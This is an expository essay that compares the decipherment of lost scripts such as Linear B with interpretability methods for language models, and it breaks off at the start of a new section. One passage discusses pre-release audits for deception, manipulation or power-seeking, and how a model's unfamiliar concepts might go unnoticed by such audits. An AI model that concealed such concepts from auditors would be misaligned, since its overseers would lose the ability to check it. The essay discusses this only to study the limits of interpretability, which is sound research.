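# Can an interpreter recover concepts absent from its own vocabulary and knowledge?

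## What decipherers and interpretability researchers are each trying to do

Interpretability is AI research that tries to work out, from the numbers inside a trained model, what concepts and knowledge the model contains. Decipherment tries to recover the meaning of writing that nobody can read any longer. In both, an interpreter studies a system that carries information in an unfamiliar form, and the interpreter's own vocabulary and knowledge may not cover that information. A decipherer may find a god or a tax that no other surviving text mentions, and a researcher may find in a model a concept that people have never needed.

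Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, invented people such as Gravos Brixuna, who comes from the fictional country of Veloria and whose favourite sport is Zephyrball. They trained a language model on made-up biographies and interviews until it had learned the facts about these people. They then took the numbers that this model computes while it processes a question about one of them, fed those numbers to a second model that had never seen the biographies, and asked the second model which country the person comes from. The second model could have answered the same question about a real celebrity from its own memory. It has no memory of Veloria, so a right answer would have to come from the numbers, and in these tests none did.

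Anyone who wanted to know about Gravos Brixuna could ask the model that learned about him, without this procedure. The invented people are useful because the researchers know the right answers and can grade the reading. They can't do that in the cases that worry people, where the right answers aren't known.

### Reading a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each word or piece of a word is to come next. It uses billions of numbers set during training and works in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. At every layer, the model computes a new list of numbers, called an activation, for every word-piece of the text. Llama-3.1-8B, the small open model used in most of the Brixuna experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so even a ten-word question produces hundreds of activations. Whatever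 the model has learned about Brixuna must show up in these activations somehow by the time it answers "Veloria". The model under study is the target, and the person or second model that tries to read it is the interpreter.

The simplest reading instrument is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one chosen property off activations. They collect activations, label each one with the right answer, and fit a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

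$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

comes out near 1 when the activation $h$ has the property and near 0 when it doesn't. The catch, as Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, point out, is that probes need labels. A probe for nationality chooses from the countries on somebody's list. If Veloria isn't on the list, the probe will never return it, however plainly the target represents it.

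Other methods start without a list. If the 4,096 numbers of an activation are coordinates, a direction is one mixture of them, and a feature is a direction that some method has picked out as a unit of meaning. The best-known of these methods is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Nobody specifies the directions beforehand, so the features have no names until a person or another model looks at the texts that activate each one and labels it.

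Researchers can also intervene, for example by steering the target. They add a vector $v$ to its activations, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$ for a chosen strength $\alpha$, and see how its behaviour changes. Pierucci and colleagues cite a direction associated with refusal. Removing it made the model refuse far less often, and adding it made the model refuse more, regardless of what the direction is called.

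The second model in the Brixuna case is a verbalizer, a language model that receives a target's activations and describes them, or answers questions about them, in words. The mechanics are less mysterious than they sound. In the version that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built, the verbalizer gets an ordinary question plus a row of placeholders, one for each activation from the target. Early in the verbalizer's own computation, each placeholder has an activation $h_i$, and the researchers add the target's activation $v_i$ to it after rescaling $v_i$ to the same length:

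$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

This uses steering for a different purpose. The added vector shifts the verbalizer's internal state, and the verbalizer then answers in English. It learns to do this from about a million training examples with checkable answers, such as whether a film review is favourable or which words came just before the ones that produced the activation.

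A verbalizer's great advantage over a probe is that it needs no list of possible answers. It could in principle produce "Veloria", but it could produce "France" just as fluently. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which presents a verbalizer for the company's Claude models, includes a description that attributes a phrase about a white jacket to a text that contains no such phrase. A fluent, specific description that the activations don't support is usually called a confabulation. Researchers want a verbalizer to provide privileged information, which Li and colleagues define as information that one can get by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting it. Repeating the content of the input text doesn't count either, since the researcher already has the text.

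### Scripts, languages and the four types of decipherment

A script is a set of written signs, while a language is what people speak. The two can vary independently. English, Turkish and Vietnamese all use the Latin script, and Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic. A decipherer can therefore be ignorant of the script, the language, or both. In *Records, Writing, and Decipherment*, the Assyriologist I. J. Gelb defined four categories according to whether the script and the language are known. He and Robert Whiting returned to these categories in *Methods of Decipherment* (1975).

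| Type | Script | Language | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | known | known | Phoenician words in Greek letters |
| I | unknown | known | Linear B, before its decipherment |
| II | known | unknown | Etruscan |
| III | unknown | unknown | the Phaistos Disk |

Type 0 is hardly a problem. Linear B, the script of Bronze Age palace records from Crete and mainland Greece, shows why the term "known language" needs care. Before Michael Ventris and John Chadwick deciphered it in 1952 and 1953, nobody had established that the tablets recorded Greek. But scholars did know Greek, and once they had made the match, they could use everything they knew about the language to read the tablets. *A Systematic Review of Computational Approaches to Deciphering Bronze Age Aegean and Cypriot Scripts* (Braović, Krstinić and colleagues, 2024) now classifies Linear B as type 0. So the types describe what the interpreter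 knows at a given date, and Gelb and Whiting treated "known" and "unknown" as categories without a sharp boundary between them.

Etruscan poses the opposite problem: its letters come from the Greek alphabet, so a student can read an inscription aloud without understanding most of it. An article in Times Higher Education describes the language as an isolate with no Indo-European relatives and calls attempts to reconstruct it from Latin and Greek fruitless.

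The Phaistos Disk, a clay disc from Crete with stamped signs on both faces, has an unknown script and an unknown language. Suppose somebody proposes that its sign of a plumed head stands for the syllable "ka". If the language were known, we could test the proposal by putting "ka" wherever the sign occurs and seeing whether words of that language begin to appear. If the script were known, the sounds would be settled and only the meanings would be in doubt. But on the Disk, the proposal yields syllables in an unknown language, so nobody can tell a good guess from a bad one. This is why the last type, an unknown script in an unknown language, is the hardest to decipher, and perhaps impossible. More generally, Gelb treats the assumed language as the test of whether a decipherment has succeeded.

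A script can be partly deciphered. According to Andrew Robinson's *Lost languages*, most scholars agree that they can read as much as 85 per cent of Maya inscriptions, though many individual glyphs remain obscure. The test he finds most useful is whether a proposed decipherment gives consistent readings of new samples of the script, preferably when someone other than the original decipherer reads them.

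### How the two tasks line up

A sign corresponds to a feature. Someone has to isolate each before anyone can ask what it means, and they can isolate it wrongly, as when an editor of inscriptions counts two handwritten variants of one sign as two signs. The corpus of inscriptions corresponds to the activations a researcher collects while the target processes many texts. A bilingual inscription corresponds to a set of labelled examples. Both contain anchors, which are points whose meaning the interpreter knows independently, such as a king's name that appears in both halves of a bilingual stone or an activation from a sentence that everybody agrees is about France.

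Gelb divides the methods of decipherment into those that use external information, especially bilingual texts, and those that work from the text itself. Interpretability methods divide similarly. Probes depend on outside labels, while sparse autoencoders work from the activations alone and their features are named afterwards. Robinson's criterion also applies, since a good label should predict what a feature does on texts the labeller never saw. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports many features whose automatic labels don't match their behaviour, either when they activate or when researchers steer with them. A dictionary of named features is therefore like a proposed decipherment that still needs testing.

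Most interpretability work so far resembles the Linear B case. The researcher already has the concept (refusal, sentiment, nationality) and wants to find out how the target encodes it. Pierucci and colleagues are interested in a case more like Etruscan. They distinguish locating a representation from saying what it means, and argue that researchers might know where a representation occurs, measure when it is active, and steer with it, yet still be unable to state what distinction the model is drawing. They say it is an empirical question whether trained models contain distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. If the sparse autoencoder has also divided the activations in the wrong places, the problem is more like the Phaistos Disk. Even then, the researcher has the large advantage of being able to run the target on any text, while decipherers cannot produce new Minoan inscriptions.

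### The conjecture about alien abstractions

How often researchers will face the Etruscan situation depends on how models' concepts change as models improve. Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, made an influential guess about this. Evan Hubinger (2019) described it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* after long exchanges with Olah. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs, and Olah commented that it was "a pretty accurate description" of his views at the time.

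Olah's guess can be drawn as a curve, with model strength on the horizontal axis and ease of interpretation on the vertical axis. Very simple models, such as a linear regression with a handful of coefficients, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are harder to interpret because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. Still stronger models can express the real concepts, so their abstractions become crisp and interpretation gets easier. Olah's example was that InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, is more interpretable than the older AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until roughly human-level performance, after which the concepts would be "still crisp but now quite alien" and models would become harder to interpret again.

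If that is right, interpretability works worst on the models people most need to check. Olah's main hope for the field was auditing, examining a model before release to see whether it has learned something dangerous. An auditor looks for deception, manipulation or power-seeking because those are categories people have. If a model had learned a dangerous distinction that people don't make, the auditor could see a clean, well-isolated feature for it and not understand what it represented.

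Olah's description of the downward slope is milder than the word "alien" suggests, though. A commenter asked him where AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, belonged on the curve. He called his answer wild speculation, but thought the program must have abstractions that human players neither have nor anticipate, and hoped that "with effort, humans can understand them". He expected abstractions on the slope to be extremely useful to anyone who can absorb them and to take more and more work to absorb, but he described no point at which understanding becomes impossible.

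All this is conjecture, and there was little evidence for it in 2019. Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post later, objected that image classifiers only appear to use human-like concepts, and that nobody could be confident that they do without knowing how the networks construct those concepts. He added that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to recover. People easily understand each other's concepts, yet neuroscientists can't identify those concepts from the brain's wiring.

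A direct test has since counted against the rising part of the curve. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people images that strongly or weakly activate a single unit of a vision model, then asked them which of two new images would activate it more. Over 130,000 answers on 767 units from nine models, people did about equally well whatever the model, getting roughly 80% right with natural images where guessing would give 50%. No newer model beat GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. AlexNet wasn't among the nine, so Olah's comparison with it may well stand, but the improvement seems to have stopped at InceptionV1, the model he used to illustrate it. The test looked only at single units, though, and a model can spread a crisp concept across many of them.

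There is suggestive evidence for the fall from vision science. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compares image classifiers with recordings from neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. As the classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard recognition test, rose to about 70%, their units predicted the neurons' activity better. Beyond that, the predictions got worse, and the more accurate models also came to rely on different parts of the picture than people do. This rise and fall has the shape Olah drew, but it measures likeness to primates, and a person can understand a strategy that no primate uses. The fall also isn't inevitable, since much of the likeness came back when the researchers trained models to attend to the parts of an image that people find important.

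Language models may behave differently, at least when their builders plan for it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports on models trained from the start with interpretable structure, across a thousandfold range of computing power. The larger models used human-understandable concepts more cleanly than the smaller ones. This is encouraging for people who can choose how to train their models, but it is weaker evidence about models trained in the ordinary way. A measure of how well a model uses human-understandable concepts would also probably miss other kinds of concepts.

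Hubinger doubted that the curve had to turn down. He suspected that the fall came from using an unaided human as the interpreter, and thought that an "amplified" overseer, roughly a person helped by AI systems, might keep interpretability rising or at least level. Verbalizers are an early form of that help. For this to work, the assisting model has to read something from the target that it doesn't already know, which the second model failed to do with Veloria, and then explain it in terms a person can follow.

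## Four ways a concept can be missing, and whether a missing concept can be learned

The model that failed to read "Veloria" lacked only a name and a fact. It already had the concepts of a country and of coming from one. An interpreter can have much more serious gaps. The target may make a distinction that the interpreter can't make at all, or use a concept that the interpreter can define but can't apply. A remedy for one of these gaps often doesn't help with another.

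Suppose the interpreter has concepts $c_1,\dots,c_n$, each of which gives an answer for any case $x$, and the target uses a concept $D$.

### Missing words and missing facts

An interpreter is missing a word when it can define $D$ from concepts it already has but has no single term for it. In symbols, it can state a rule $g$ such that

$$D(x) = g(c_1(x),\dots,c_n(x))$$

for every case $x$. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, give the example of fierljeppen, a Dutch sport in which people jump onto a pole standing in a canal and try to vault as far as they can. Most readers have now acquired a rough concept of fierljeppen, because they already knew about canals, poles and jumping.

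The Egyptian word *maat* is a harder case. Egyptologists explain it as truth, justice and the right order of the world, which the king had to uphold. English has all of these ideas but no single word for them together, so scholars often just write "maat" and let readers pick up its use. Sumerian *me* is harder still. The *me* are powers, offices and customs that belong to the gods, and a poem about the goddess Inanna lists around a hundred of them, including kingship, deceit, the scribe's craft and the plundering of cities. Anyone can learn the list, but that wouldn't settle whether a Sumerian would have counted beekeeping as a *me*, as a real definition would. An untranslated term can therefore mean that scholars have the concept and lack only a word, or that they know how the term is used in the surviving texts but not where it stops applying. New texts are the best way to find out which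 is true.

An interpreter is missing a fact when it has every concept in a statement but doesn't know that the statement is true. Suppose the target has learned that a certain clerk's birthplace is Leeds. The interpreter knows what a birthplace is and where Leeds is, so it can write the correct sentence, but it can also write the same sentence about York or Hull, and it can't work out which is true from its concepts alone. Veloria is a slightly different case because the name is also new, but the phrase "a country called Veloria" supplies the missing concept, and the hard part is still learning that Brixuna comes from there.

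### Missing distinctions and missing abilities

An interpreter is missing a distinction when the target separates cases that the interpreter treats alike, and no combination of the interpreter's concepts draws the same line. There are then two cases $x$ and $y$ with

$$c_i(x) = c_i(y) \text{ for every } i, \quad\text{but}\quad D(x) \neq D(y).$$

Any rule $g$ receives the same inputs in both cases and has to return the same answer, so no definition of any length can tell them apart.

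Colour-blindness comes close to this. Most people have three types of cone cell in the eye, so a light produces three responses, $(L, M, S)$. Someone without $L$ cones gets only $(M, S)$, so two lights that differ only in $L$ look the same to them, and no later processing can restore the difference. But a colour-blind physicist can still define red light by its wavelength and measure it with an instrument. A coloured filter can also help by turning a difference in hue into a difference in brightness. So whether a distinction is missing depends on the interpreter's senses and instruments as well as its concepts.

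An interpreter is missing an ability when it couldn't apply a concept even after a full explanation, because applying it takes computation that the interpreter can't do. One example is the concept of a chess position in which White, to move, can force a win. The definition is easy for anyone who knows the rules to follow: White can force a win if some move gives checkmate, or leaves Black only with replies after which White can still force a win. But if each side has about 30 legal moves, looking ten half-moves ahead means considering $30^{10}$ (roughly 590 trillion) lines of play, which would take about 19 million years at one line per second. Good players and programs skip most of those lines, but some positions still need far more search than any person can do. A program could tell the player that White wins, but that would supply a missing fact about one position without making the player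 better at judging others.

### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a new concept

The obvious remedy for a missing distinction is to learn it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for more than thirty years that this is impossible, at least as psychologists usually understand learning. The core of his argument, from *The Language of Thought* (1975), goes like this:

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it applies to and confirm one of them.
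2. The learner has to state each hypothesis in concepts it already has.
3. So the learner could already express whatever it ends up with, and learning never increases what a mind can express.

In a typical laboratory task, people see shapes, hear which ones are "daxes", and work out that a dax is anything small or red. They can't test that idea unless they can already think SMALL, RED and OR. Statistical learning has the same limit. By Bayes' rule, a learner that sees data $d$ updates its confidence in a hypothesis $h$ to

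$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}.$$

If $h$ isn't among the hypotheses the learner started with, then $P(h) = 0$, and no amount of data can raise it. Fodor therefore said that these experiments study how people fix their beliefs about concepts they already have. Rule and Piantadosi point out that one can say the same about neural networks, since the architecture fixes the possible weight settings before training begins. If Fodor is right, training a verbalizer only selects from what it could have expressed anyway.

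In 1981 Fodor added that most concepts with a one-word name have no definition. Philosophers and linguists had repeatedly failed to define even ordinary verbs such as "paint" in simpler terms. If a learner can't build these concepts out of simpler ones, they must be innate, including CARBURETOR. Fodor admitted that he wasn't convinced. In 2008 he dropped the claim about definitions and argued that nobody learns even a concept made of familiar parts, because to test whether the daxes are the green or triangular things, a person must already be able to think of things as green or triangular. He concluded that "the whole notion of concept learning is per se confused".

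The philosopher Hilary Putnam replied that evolution can't have prepared anyone for carburetors. This is a good reason to think that something is wrong with the argument, but it doesn't identify the mistake.

### Learning without hypotheses

Premise 1 is the easiest to attack. Someone who memorises a phone number doesn't guess the number first and then look for evidence. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, argue that people learn many concepts just as directly. A person who has the concepts BLACK and SWAN forms the concept BLACK SWAN on first seeing a black swan, without confirming a hypothesis. A logic student likewise learns what a valid argument is just by hearing the definition.

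Those concepts are combinations of old ones, so a follower of Fodor could grant both examples and still deny that anybody gains expressive power. ZEBRA matters more, because Fodor held that it has no parts. On his theory of meaning, ZEBRA is about zebras because zebras reliably activate it, and if horses sometimes activate it too, they do so only because zebras do. Margolis and Laurence describe how a learner could set up this link. She sees some zebras and stores their shape, markings and way of moving under a new mental symbol. She also assumes that animals of one kind share a hidden nature, so she will withdraw the label from an animal she discovers is a painted horse. She never states what makes something a zebra. The machinery she starts with isn't specific to zebras and would have given her GIRAFFE if she had seen giraffes.

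Fodor objected that the learner in the zebra example learns a theory about zebras and acquires the concept only as a side effect. He noted that the ancient Greeks could think about stars even though they believed stars were holes in the heavens, and he questioned whether connecting a mind to the right things by luck, through a false theory, should count as learning. Margolis and Laurence answer that a few lucky cases don't show that every case is lucky, any more than penguins show that birds can't fly. They seem right, though they concede that they have no definition of learning. An interpreter can do without a definition as long as contact with cases reliably produces a concept that picks out the right things. The zebra example shows how that could work, provided the learner can perceive the difference between zebras and horses.

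The same paper answers the 2008 argument with the example of a dancer who missed a class. She watches the others practise a Scottish dance with eight figures and keeps correcting her mental description until only one figure is missing, and then she spots it. She now has all the evidence she needs, and only afterwards puts the full sequence together. The evidence came before the concept, so the process isn't circular. But she already had concepts for all the figures, so the example doesn't count against premise 2.

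### Placeholders and the number words

The psychologist Susan Carey rejects both premises. Her main example, in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), is how children learn to count. She argues that before children learn number words, they have three ways to represent quantity. They have an approximate sense of number that can't distinguish 10 from 11. They can keep track of up to three or four individual objects. They also understand grammatical markers such as "a" and "some". None of these can represent exactly seven. Adults in cultures without a count list, such as the Pirahã of the Amazon, show no sign of having any other way to represent number.

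Shortly after their second birthday, American middle-class children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" while pointing at things. At first the words mean no more to them than "a, b, c, d" would. Carey calls such symbols placeholders because they have only an order. Over the next year and a half or so, children work out what "one" means, then "two", then "three" and sometimes "four", by matching each word to a remembered model of a small set. Then they notice that counting three things ends on the word they already know means three. By analogy, they conclude that each next word on the list means one more thing in the set. Carey calls this process Quinean bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. If she is right, children end up with concepts they couldn't have defined beforehand.

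The philosopher Georges Rey, in *Innate and Learned* (2014), replies that bootstrapping presupposes what it is supposed to explain. A child must understand the analogy to use it, and understanding it requires already being able to represent "one more". Lance Rips and colleagues had raised a similar objection with a counterexample. The meanings of the first few number words also fit a system that starts again after ten, so that "eleven" means one and "twelve" means two. No child concludes this, perhaps because children already have something equivalent to the natural numbers.

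Rey also distinguishes possessing a concept from manifesting it. A person manifests a concept if she can use it now, and possesses it if she could come to manifest it. On his view, Carey's evidence concerns only what children manifest, while expressive power depends on what they possess. Carey calls this notion of possession "unproblematic, but empty", since it implies that everyone possesses from birth every concept they will ever use. She has a point, but she also concedes that whether counting adds expressive power depends on the logic already available to the child, which psychologists have hardly studied.

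### A program that learns to count

A computer model makes the dispute more concrete because its starting concepts are listed. In *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012) gave a program the order of the count list, the logical words "and", "or", "not" and "if", tests for whether a set has exactly one, two or three members, operations such as removing a member from a set, and recursion, which lets a rule refer to itself. They did not give it a successor function, which turns the concept of any number into the concept of the next.

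The program then received simulated examples of sets paired with number words, in roughly the proportions in which the words occur in speech to young children. It looked for a rule that explained the examples, with a preference for short rules and a penalty for recursion. After 200 examples, this rule ranked first:

$$L(S)=\begin{cases}\text{“one”} & \text{if } S \text{ has one member}\\[2pt] \text{next}\big(L(S \text{ minus one member})\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

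Given three ducks, the rule removes two, leaving one duck and the word "one". It then moves forward one word in the list of number words for each duck it removed, which gives "three". The same rule works for any number of ducks up to the length of the list.

The program went through the same stages as children. It learned "one", then "two", then "three", and then the whole list at once. When the researchers trained it on a system that starts again after five, it learned that system instead. This is a good answer to Rips and colleagues, because it shows that a learner able to consider the odd systems can still reject them on the evidence. The timing of the final jump is less impressive, because it depends on the size of the penalty for recursion, which the researchers could adjust. Without an extra penalty, the jump came too early.

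Carey argues that the program doesn't refute Fodor and isn't bootstrapping in her sense. It tests hypotheses built from concepts it already has, as premises 1 and 2 require, so it could express the counting rule from the start. She also doubts that toddlers have a logic as rich as the program's. The two accounts make different predictions. A child who heard only the first three number words could make Carey's analogy, but Piantadosi and colleagues say that their learner would never learn the counting rule from those words, because a simpler rule would explain everything it had heard.

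Carey is right about the expressive power. But after training, the program could answer "seven" when shown seven ducks, which it couldn't do before. If Fodor's conclusion is compatible with that, it is much less alarming for an interpreter than it sounds.

### How much of a concept a learner already has

Rule and Piantadosi go further and accept that people never gain expressive power, because people have none left to gain. Given unlimited time and paper, a person can carry out any computation that a computer can, so if concepts are computations, people can already express every concept. They also reject Fodor's claim that most concepts have no parts, arguing that a concept that isn't made of simpler concepts can still be made of simpler computations, much as a text file is made of bits and not of smaller text files. "Paint" might be so hard to define because nobody has names for the simpler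 computations that make up the concept. If so, a feature in a language model could also be perfectly precise and have no precise definition in English.

Instead of asking whether a learner has a concept $c$, they ask how much of it the learner has:

$$\text{degree of possession} = T(c) - R(c)$$

$T(c)$ is the number of bits it takes to specify the concept, and $R(c)$ is the number that the learner still has to get from outside. Word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits, illustrate the difference. Any word processor can produce the book if somebody types it in, but nearly all of the bits then come from the typist. A program with nineteen unlabelled buttons, one per chapter, needs only the order in which to press them, which is $\log_2 19! \approx 57$ bits. The two programs count the same under Rey's notion of possession, which seems like a serious defect.

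The relevant quantity for an interpreter is $R(c)$. The second model in the Brixuna experiment could always have produced the string "Veloria". Picking one of about 195 real countries takes fewer than 8 bits, and spelling out a seven-letter name takes at most 33. The activations had to supply only those few bits.

$R(c)$ can also be larger than $T(c)$. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that this happens when people used to Newtonian space and time try to learn relativity, because they need extra information to overcome their bias. A verbalizer trained on human descriptions may have the same trouble with a concept that people don't use. If a learner's machinery can't form the concept at all, $R(c)$ is infinite, as with the missing cone cells.

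The measure misses the case where a student has a concept's definition but can't apply it in a reasonable time. A short program can define a forced win in chess, so $T(c)$ is small and a student can soon learn the whole definition, but the program takes too long to run. What psychologists call chunking partly helps. If a mind can combine only five symbols at once, it can't form a thought that needs six. But if it first builds two chunks of three symbols and names each chunk, the same thought needs only two. So having a single word for something can make new thoughts possible, even when the definition was already available.

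### Davidson on untranslatable languages

All of this assumes that an interpreter can tell when a concept is missing. That assumption may fail when every concept is missing. Davidson (1974) argues in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that nothing could count as evidence of a wholly untranslatable language.

Davidson's target is conceptual relativism, the view that different people or cultures might have concepts so different that neither could express what the other believes. He identifies a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that translate into one another, so a wholly alien scheme would need a language that nobody could translate into ours. But he suggests that any evidence that we can't interpret an activity at all is equally evidence that it isn't speech. He thinks this is true but doesn't want to settle the question by definition, so he looks for a way to test whether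 something is a language without relying on translation.

He considers two candidates. Perhaps a language is whatever organises the world or experience. But one can only organise a closet by arranging the things in it, and a language that arranges the same things as ours is one that we can at least partly translate. Or perhaps a language is whatever fits the evidence. For a theory to fit all possible evidence, Davidson argues, is simply for it to be true, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable". Here he relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for each sentence $s$ of that language, a statement of the form

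$$s \text{ is true if and only if } p,$$

where $p$ is a translation of $s$ into our own language. Davidson concludes that we have no grasp of truth, as applied to a language, that is independent of translation.

This last step is the most doubtful. If visitors from Saturn landed a spacecraft and repaired it while making noises at one another, we would suspect that many of the noises were true sentences before we had translated any of them. Davidson could answer that we'd only be guessing until we had matched some noises to the engine and the tools, and that matching them is the beginning of translation. Scholars treat the Phaistos Disk as writing because it resembles other writing. Although it hasn't been translated, nobody has shown that it couldn't be if we had more text, so it isn't a counterexample either.

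Davidson grants that translation can partly fail, since one language may have a simple term that no term in another matches. He says we can be clear about such a breakdown when we can translate most of what surrounds it. Egyptologists, for example, know that English has no word for *maat* because they can read the rest of the sentence. All four kinds of absence are local in this way, so his argument against total failure does not rule them out.

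Davidson still denies that partial failure rescues conceptual relativism. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend calls it a handsome yawl. (Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands.) Either he has misjudged the boat or he uses the word "yawl" differently. To interpret him, we have to assume that he is right about most things, which Davidson calls charity, and then choose the account that makes the best sense of everything else he says. Davidson thinks no evidence can force us to attribute a disagreement to different concepts rather than different beliefs. This conclusion is close to Quine's doctrine that translation is indeterminate.

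Interpretability researchers face the same choice. If a feature labeled "coffee" also activates on texts about coffins, the target may be representing coffee and making mistakes, or the feature may track the letters "coff". Researchers can at least run more texts to see which account predicts better. They also start with plenty of common ground, since language models learn from human writing and answer in human languages. A program like AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games, offers less common ground. For language models, the realistic worry is a local gap that nobody notices because the translation around it reads smoothly.

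### What an interpreter needs in each case

When the interpreter lacks a word for a concept, it needs a definition. A verbalizer could supply one in a sentence, and researchers can test it on new texts as they would any other label. If the definition keeps failing on borderline cases, as it might with *me*, the interpreter was probably missing a distinction as well.

An interpreter that lacks a fact has to get it from a source that has it. It can't check the answer by reasoning alone, so either the source must be trustworthy or the answer must be too specific to be a lucky guess, as "Veloria" would have been.

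To learn a missing distinction, an interpreter must train on examples from both sides of it. Until then, a newly coined word can serve as a placeholder, as number words do for a two-year-old. The examples have to reach the interpreter in a form that preserves the difference. Thousands of correctly labelled colour samples won't help someone who sees them all alike, and a verbalizer that receives activations from the wrong layer could have the same problem.

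When the ability is missing, the interpreter needs more computation, which may mean more time, better chunks or another machine to do the search. Explanations and examples aren't enough. A person who relies on the machine can use its evaluations and perhaps check a few by playing the positions out. But she still can't make the judgement herself, and when the search is too long to check, she has to decide how far to trust the machine.

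## What the relations among signs reveal

The decipherer of a lost script has no definitions or labelled examples, only the signs and their relations to one another, such as which signs occur together and which replace each other in otherwise identical words. These relations make up the script's structure, and anyone can describe them without knowing what any sign means. The decipherment of Linear B shows how much an interpreter can learn from them.

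### Kober's sets of three words

The archaeologist Arthur Evans found the first large group of Linear B tablets at Knossos in Crete in 1900. Apart from pictures of people and goods, the script has just under 90 signs. According to Braović and colleagues, alphabets have at most 36 signs, while pure syllabaries, in which each sign stands for a syllable such as "ta", have between 40 and 90. So Linear B was probably a syllabary.

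In the 1940s the American classicist Alice Kober collected words that begin alike and end differently. Some came in sets of three, like these two, in which each number stands for a sign:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Long form | 26-67-37-36 | 70-52-41-36 |
| Long form, other ending | 26-67-37-57 | 70-52-41-57 |
| Short form | 26-67-05 | 70-52-12 |

Kober took this as evidence of inflection, where a word's ending changes with its role in the sentence. She then considered how a syllabary would spell an inflected word. In Latin, "master" can be *dominus*, *domini* or *domino*. Divided into syllables, these become do-mi-nu-s, do-mi-ni and do-mi-no. The stem is *domin-*, so a single sign spells its last consonant and the first vowel of the ending. The signs for nu, ni and no look nothing alike, but all three syllables begin with n.

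In set A, sign 37 gives way to sign 05 at the point where the stem seems to meet the ending. If that is right, 37 and 05 share a consonant and differ in their vowel, and so do 41 and 12 in set B. The two sets can also be compared with each other. Signs 37 and 41 come before the same endings, so they probably share a vowel, as do 05 and 12. This gives a small grid:

| | Vowel 1 | Vowel 2 |
|---|---|---|
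| Consonant 1 | 37 | 05 |
| Consonant 2 | 41 | 12 |

In 1948 Kober published a grid of ten signs that doesn't depend on what any word means or how any sign sounds. She did use her knowledge of other languages, such as Akkadian, another inflected language with a syllabic script, which splits its words in the same way. But that is general knowledge about how such languages behave, and it would have helped her just as much if the tablets had been in Hittite.

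### Ventris's grid and the Cretan place names

Michael Ventris, an English architect, extended the grid to five vowels and fifteen consonants. He used new tablets from Pylos on the Greek mainland, a reliable list of signs by the American scholar Emmett Bennett, and further alternations, such as those between masculine and feminine forms.

Even a perfect grid can't name its own rows and columns. Suppose somebody had told Ventris which five vowels and fifteen consonants the language used, but not which was which. He could still have labelled the grid in

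$$5! \times 15! \approx 157 \text{ trillion}$$

ways. On the other hand, the grid made every correct guess very valuable, because naming one sign names its whole row and its whole column.

Ventris used outside knowledge at this step, in 1952. Sign 08 is common at the beginning of words and rare elsewhere, as plain vowels are in a syllabary, so he guessed that it was "a". He also guessed that two other signs were "na" and "ti", because they resembled the signs for those syllables in the Cypriot syllabary, a later script that scholars could already read. Resemblance is weak evidence, since similar signs in different scripts often have different sounds. But if these two guesses were right, Ventris had the rows for n and t and the columns for a and i, and the sign in row n and column i had to be "ni".

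That turned the word 08-73-30-12 into a-?-ni-?. Ventris tried the names of Cretan towns, which often survive a change of language, and thought of Amnisos, the harbour near Knossos that Homer mentions. A syllabary would have to spell it roughly as a-mi-ni-so. Sign 12 was then "so", which identified the sounds of another row and another column. The grid now gave sign 52 the value "no", so the short form in set B read ?o-no-so, which is Knossos. Sign 05 in the small grid above shares its consonant with "ti" and its vowel with "so", which means it must be "to". The short form in set A therefore read ru-ki-to, the town of Luktos.

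Names had also helped scholars start reading Egyptian and Persian texts, but names alone don't identify a language, because any language can borrow them. Ventris put his new values into ordinary words and started to find Greek. The word before totals was to-so or to-sa, close to the Greek for "so many", and two words in lists of women and children read ko-wo and ko-wa, early forms of "boy" and "girl". He had expected a relative of Etruscan, and he introduced the Greek idea to his colleagues as a frivolous digression. His surprise counts in favour of the result, since he wasn't fitting the signs to a language he wanted to find. He was also lucky that the language was a known one. Many of the same values seem to work in the older script Linear A, but the words they produce there are in a language nobody recognises.

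The most convincing check came from a tablet that Ventris hadn't used. The American archaeologist Carl Blegen dug it up at Pylos in 1952 and tried Ventris's values on it in the spring of 1953. Next to a picture of a cauldron on three legs, he read ti-ri-po-de, or "tripods". The word qe-to-ro-we, which begins with an old form of "four", stood next to a pot with four handles. A pot with three handles had ti-ri-o-we, and one with no handles had a-no-we. Blegen wrote to Ventris asking whether coincidence could be ruled out. It more or less could, because the pictures showed what the words ought to mean and Ventris had fixed the sounds beforehand. Blegen's reading also met Robinson's test, which requires someone other than the decipherer to read new text consistently.

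### Matching hues to signs

How much can structure settle without any guesses about sound or meaning? A smaller puzzle lets us count.

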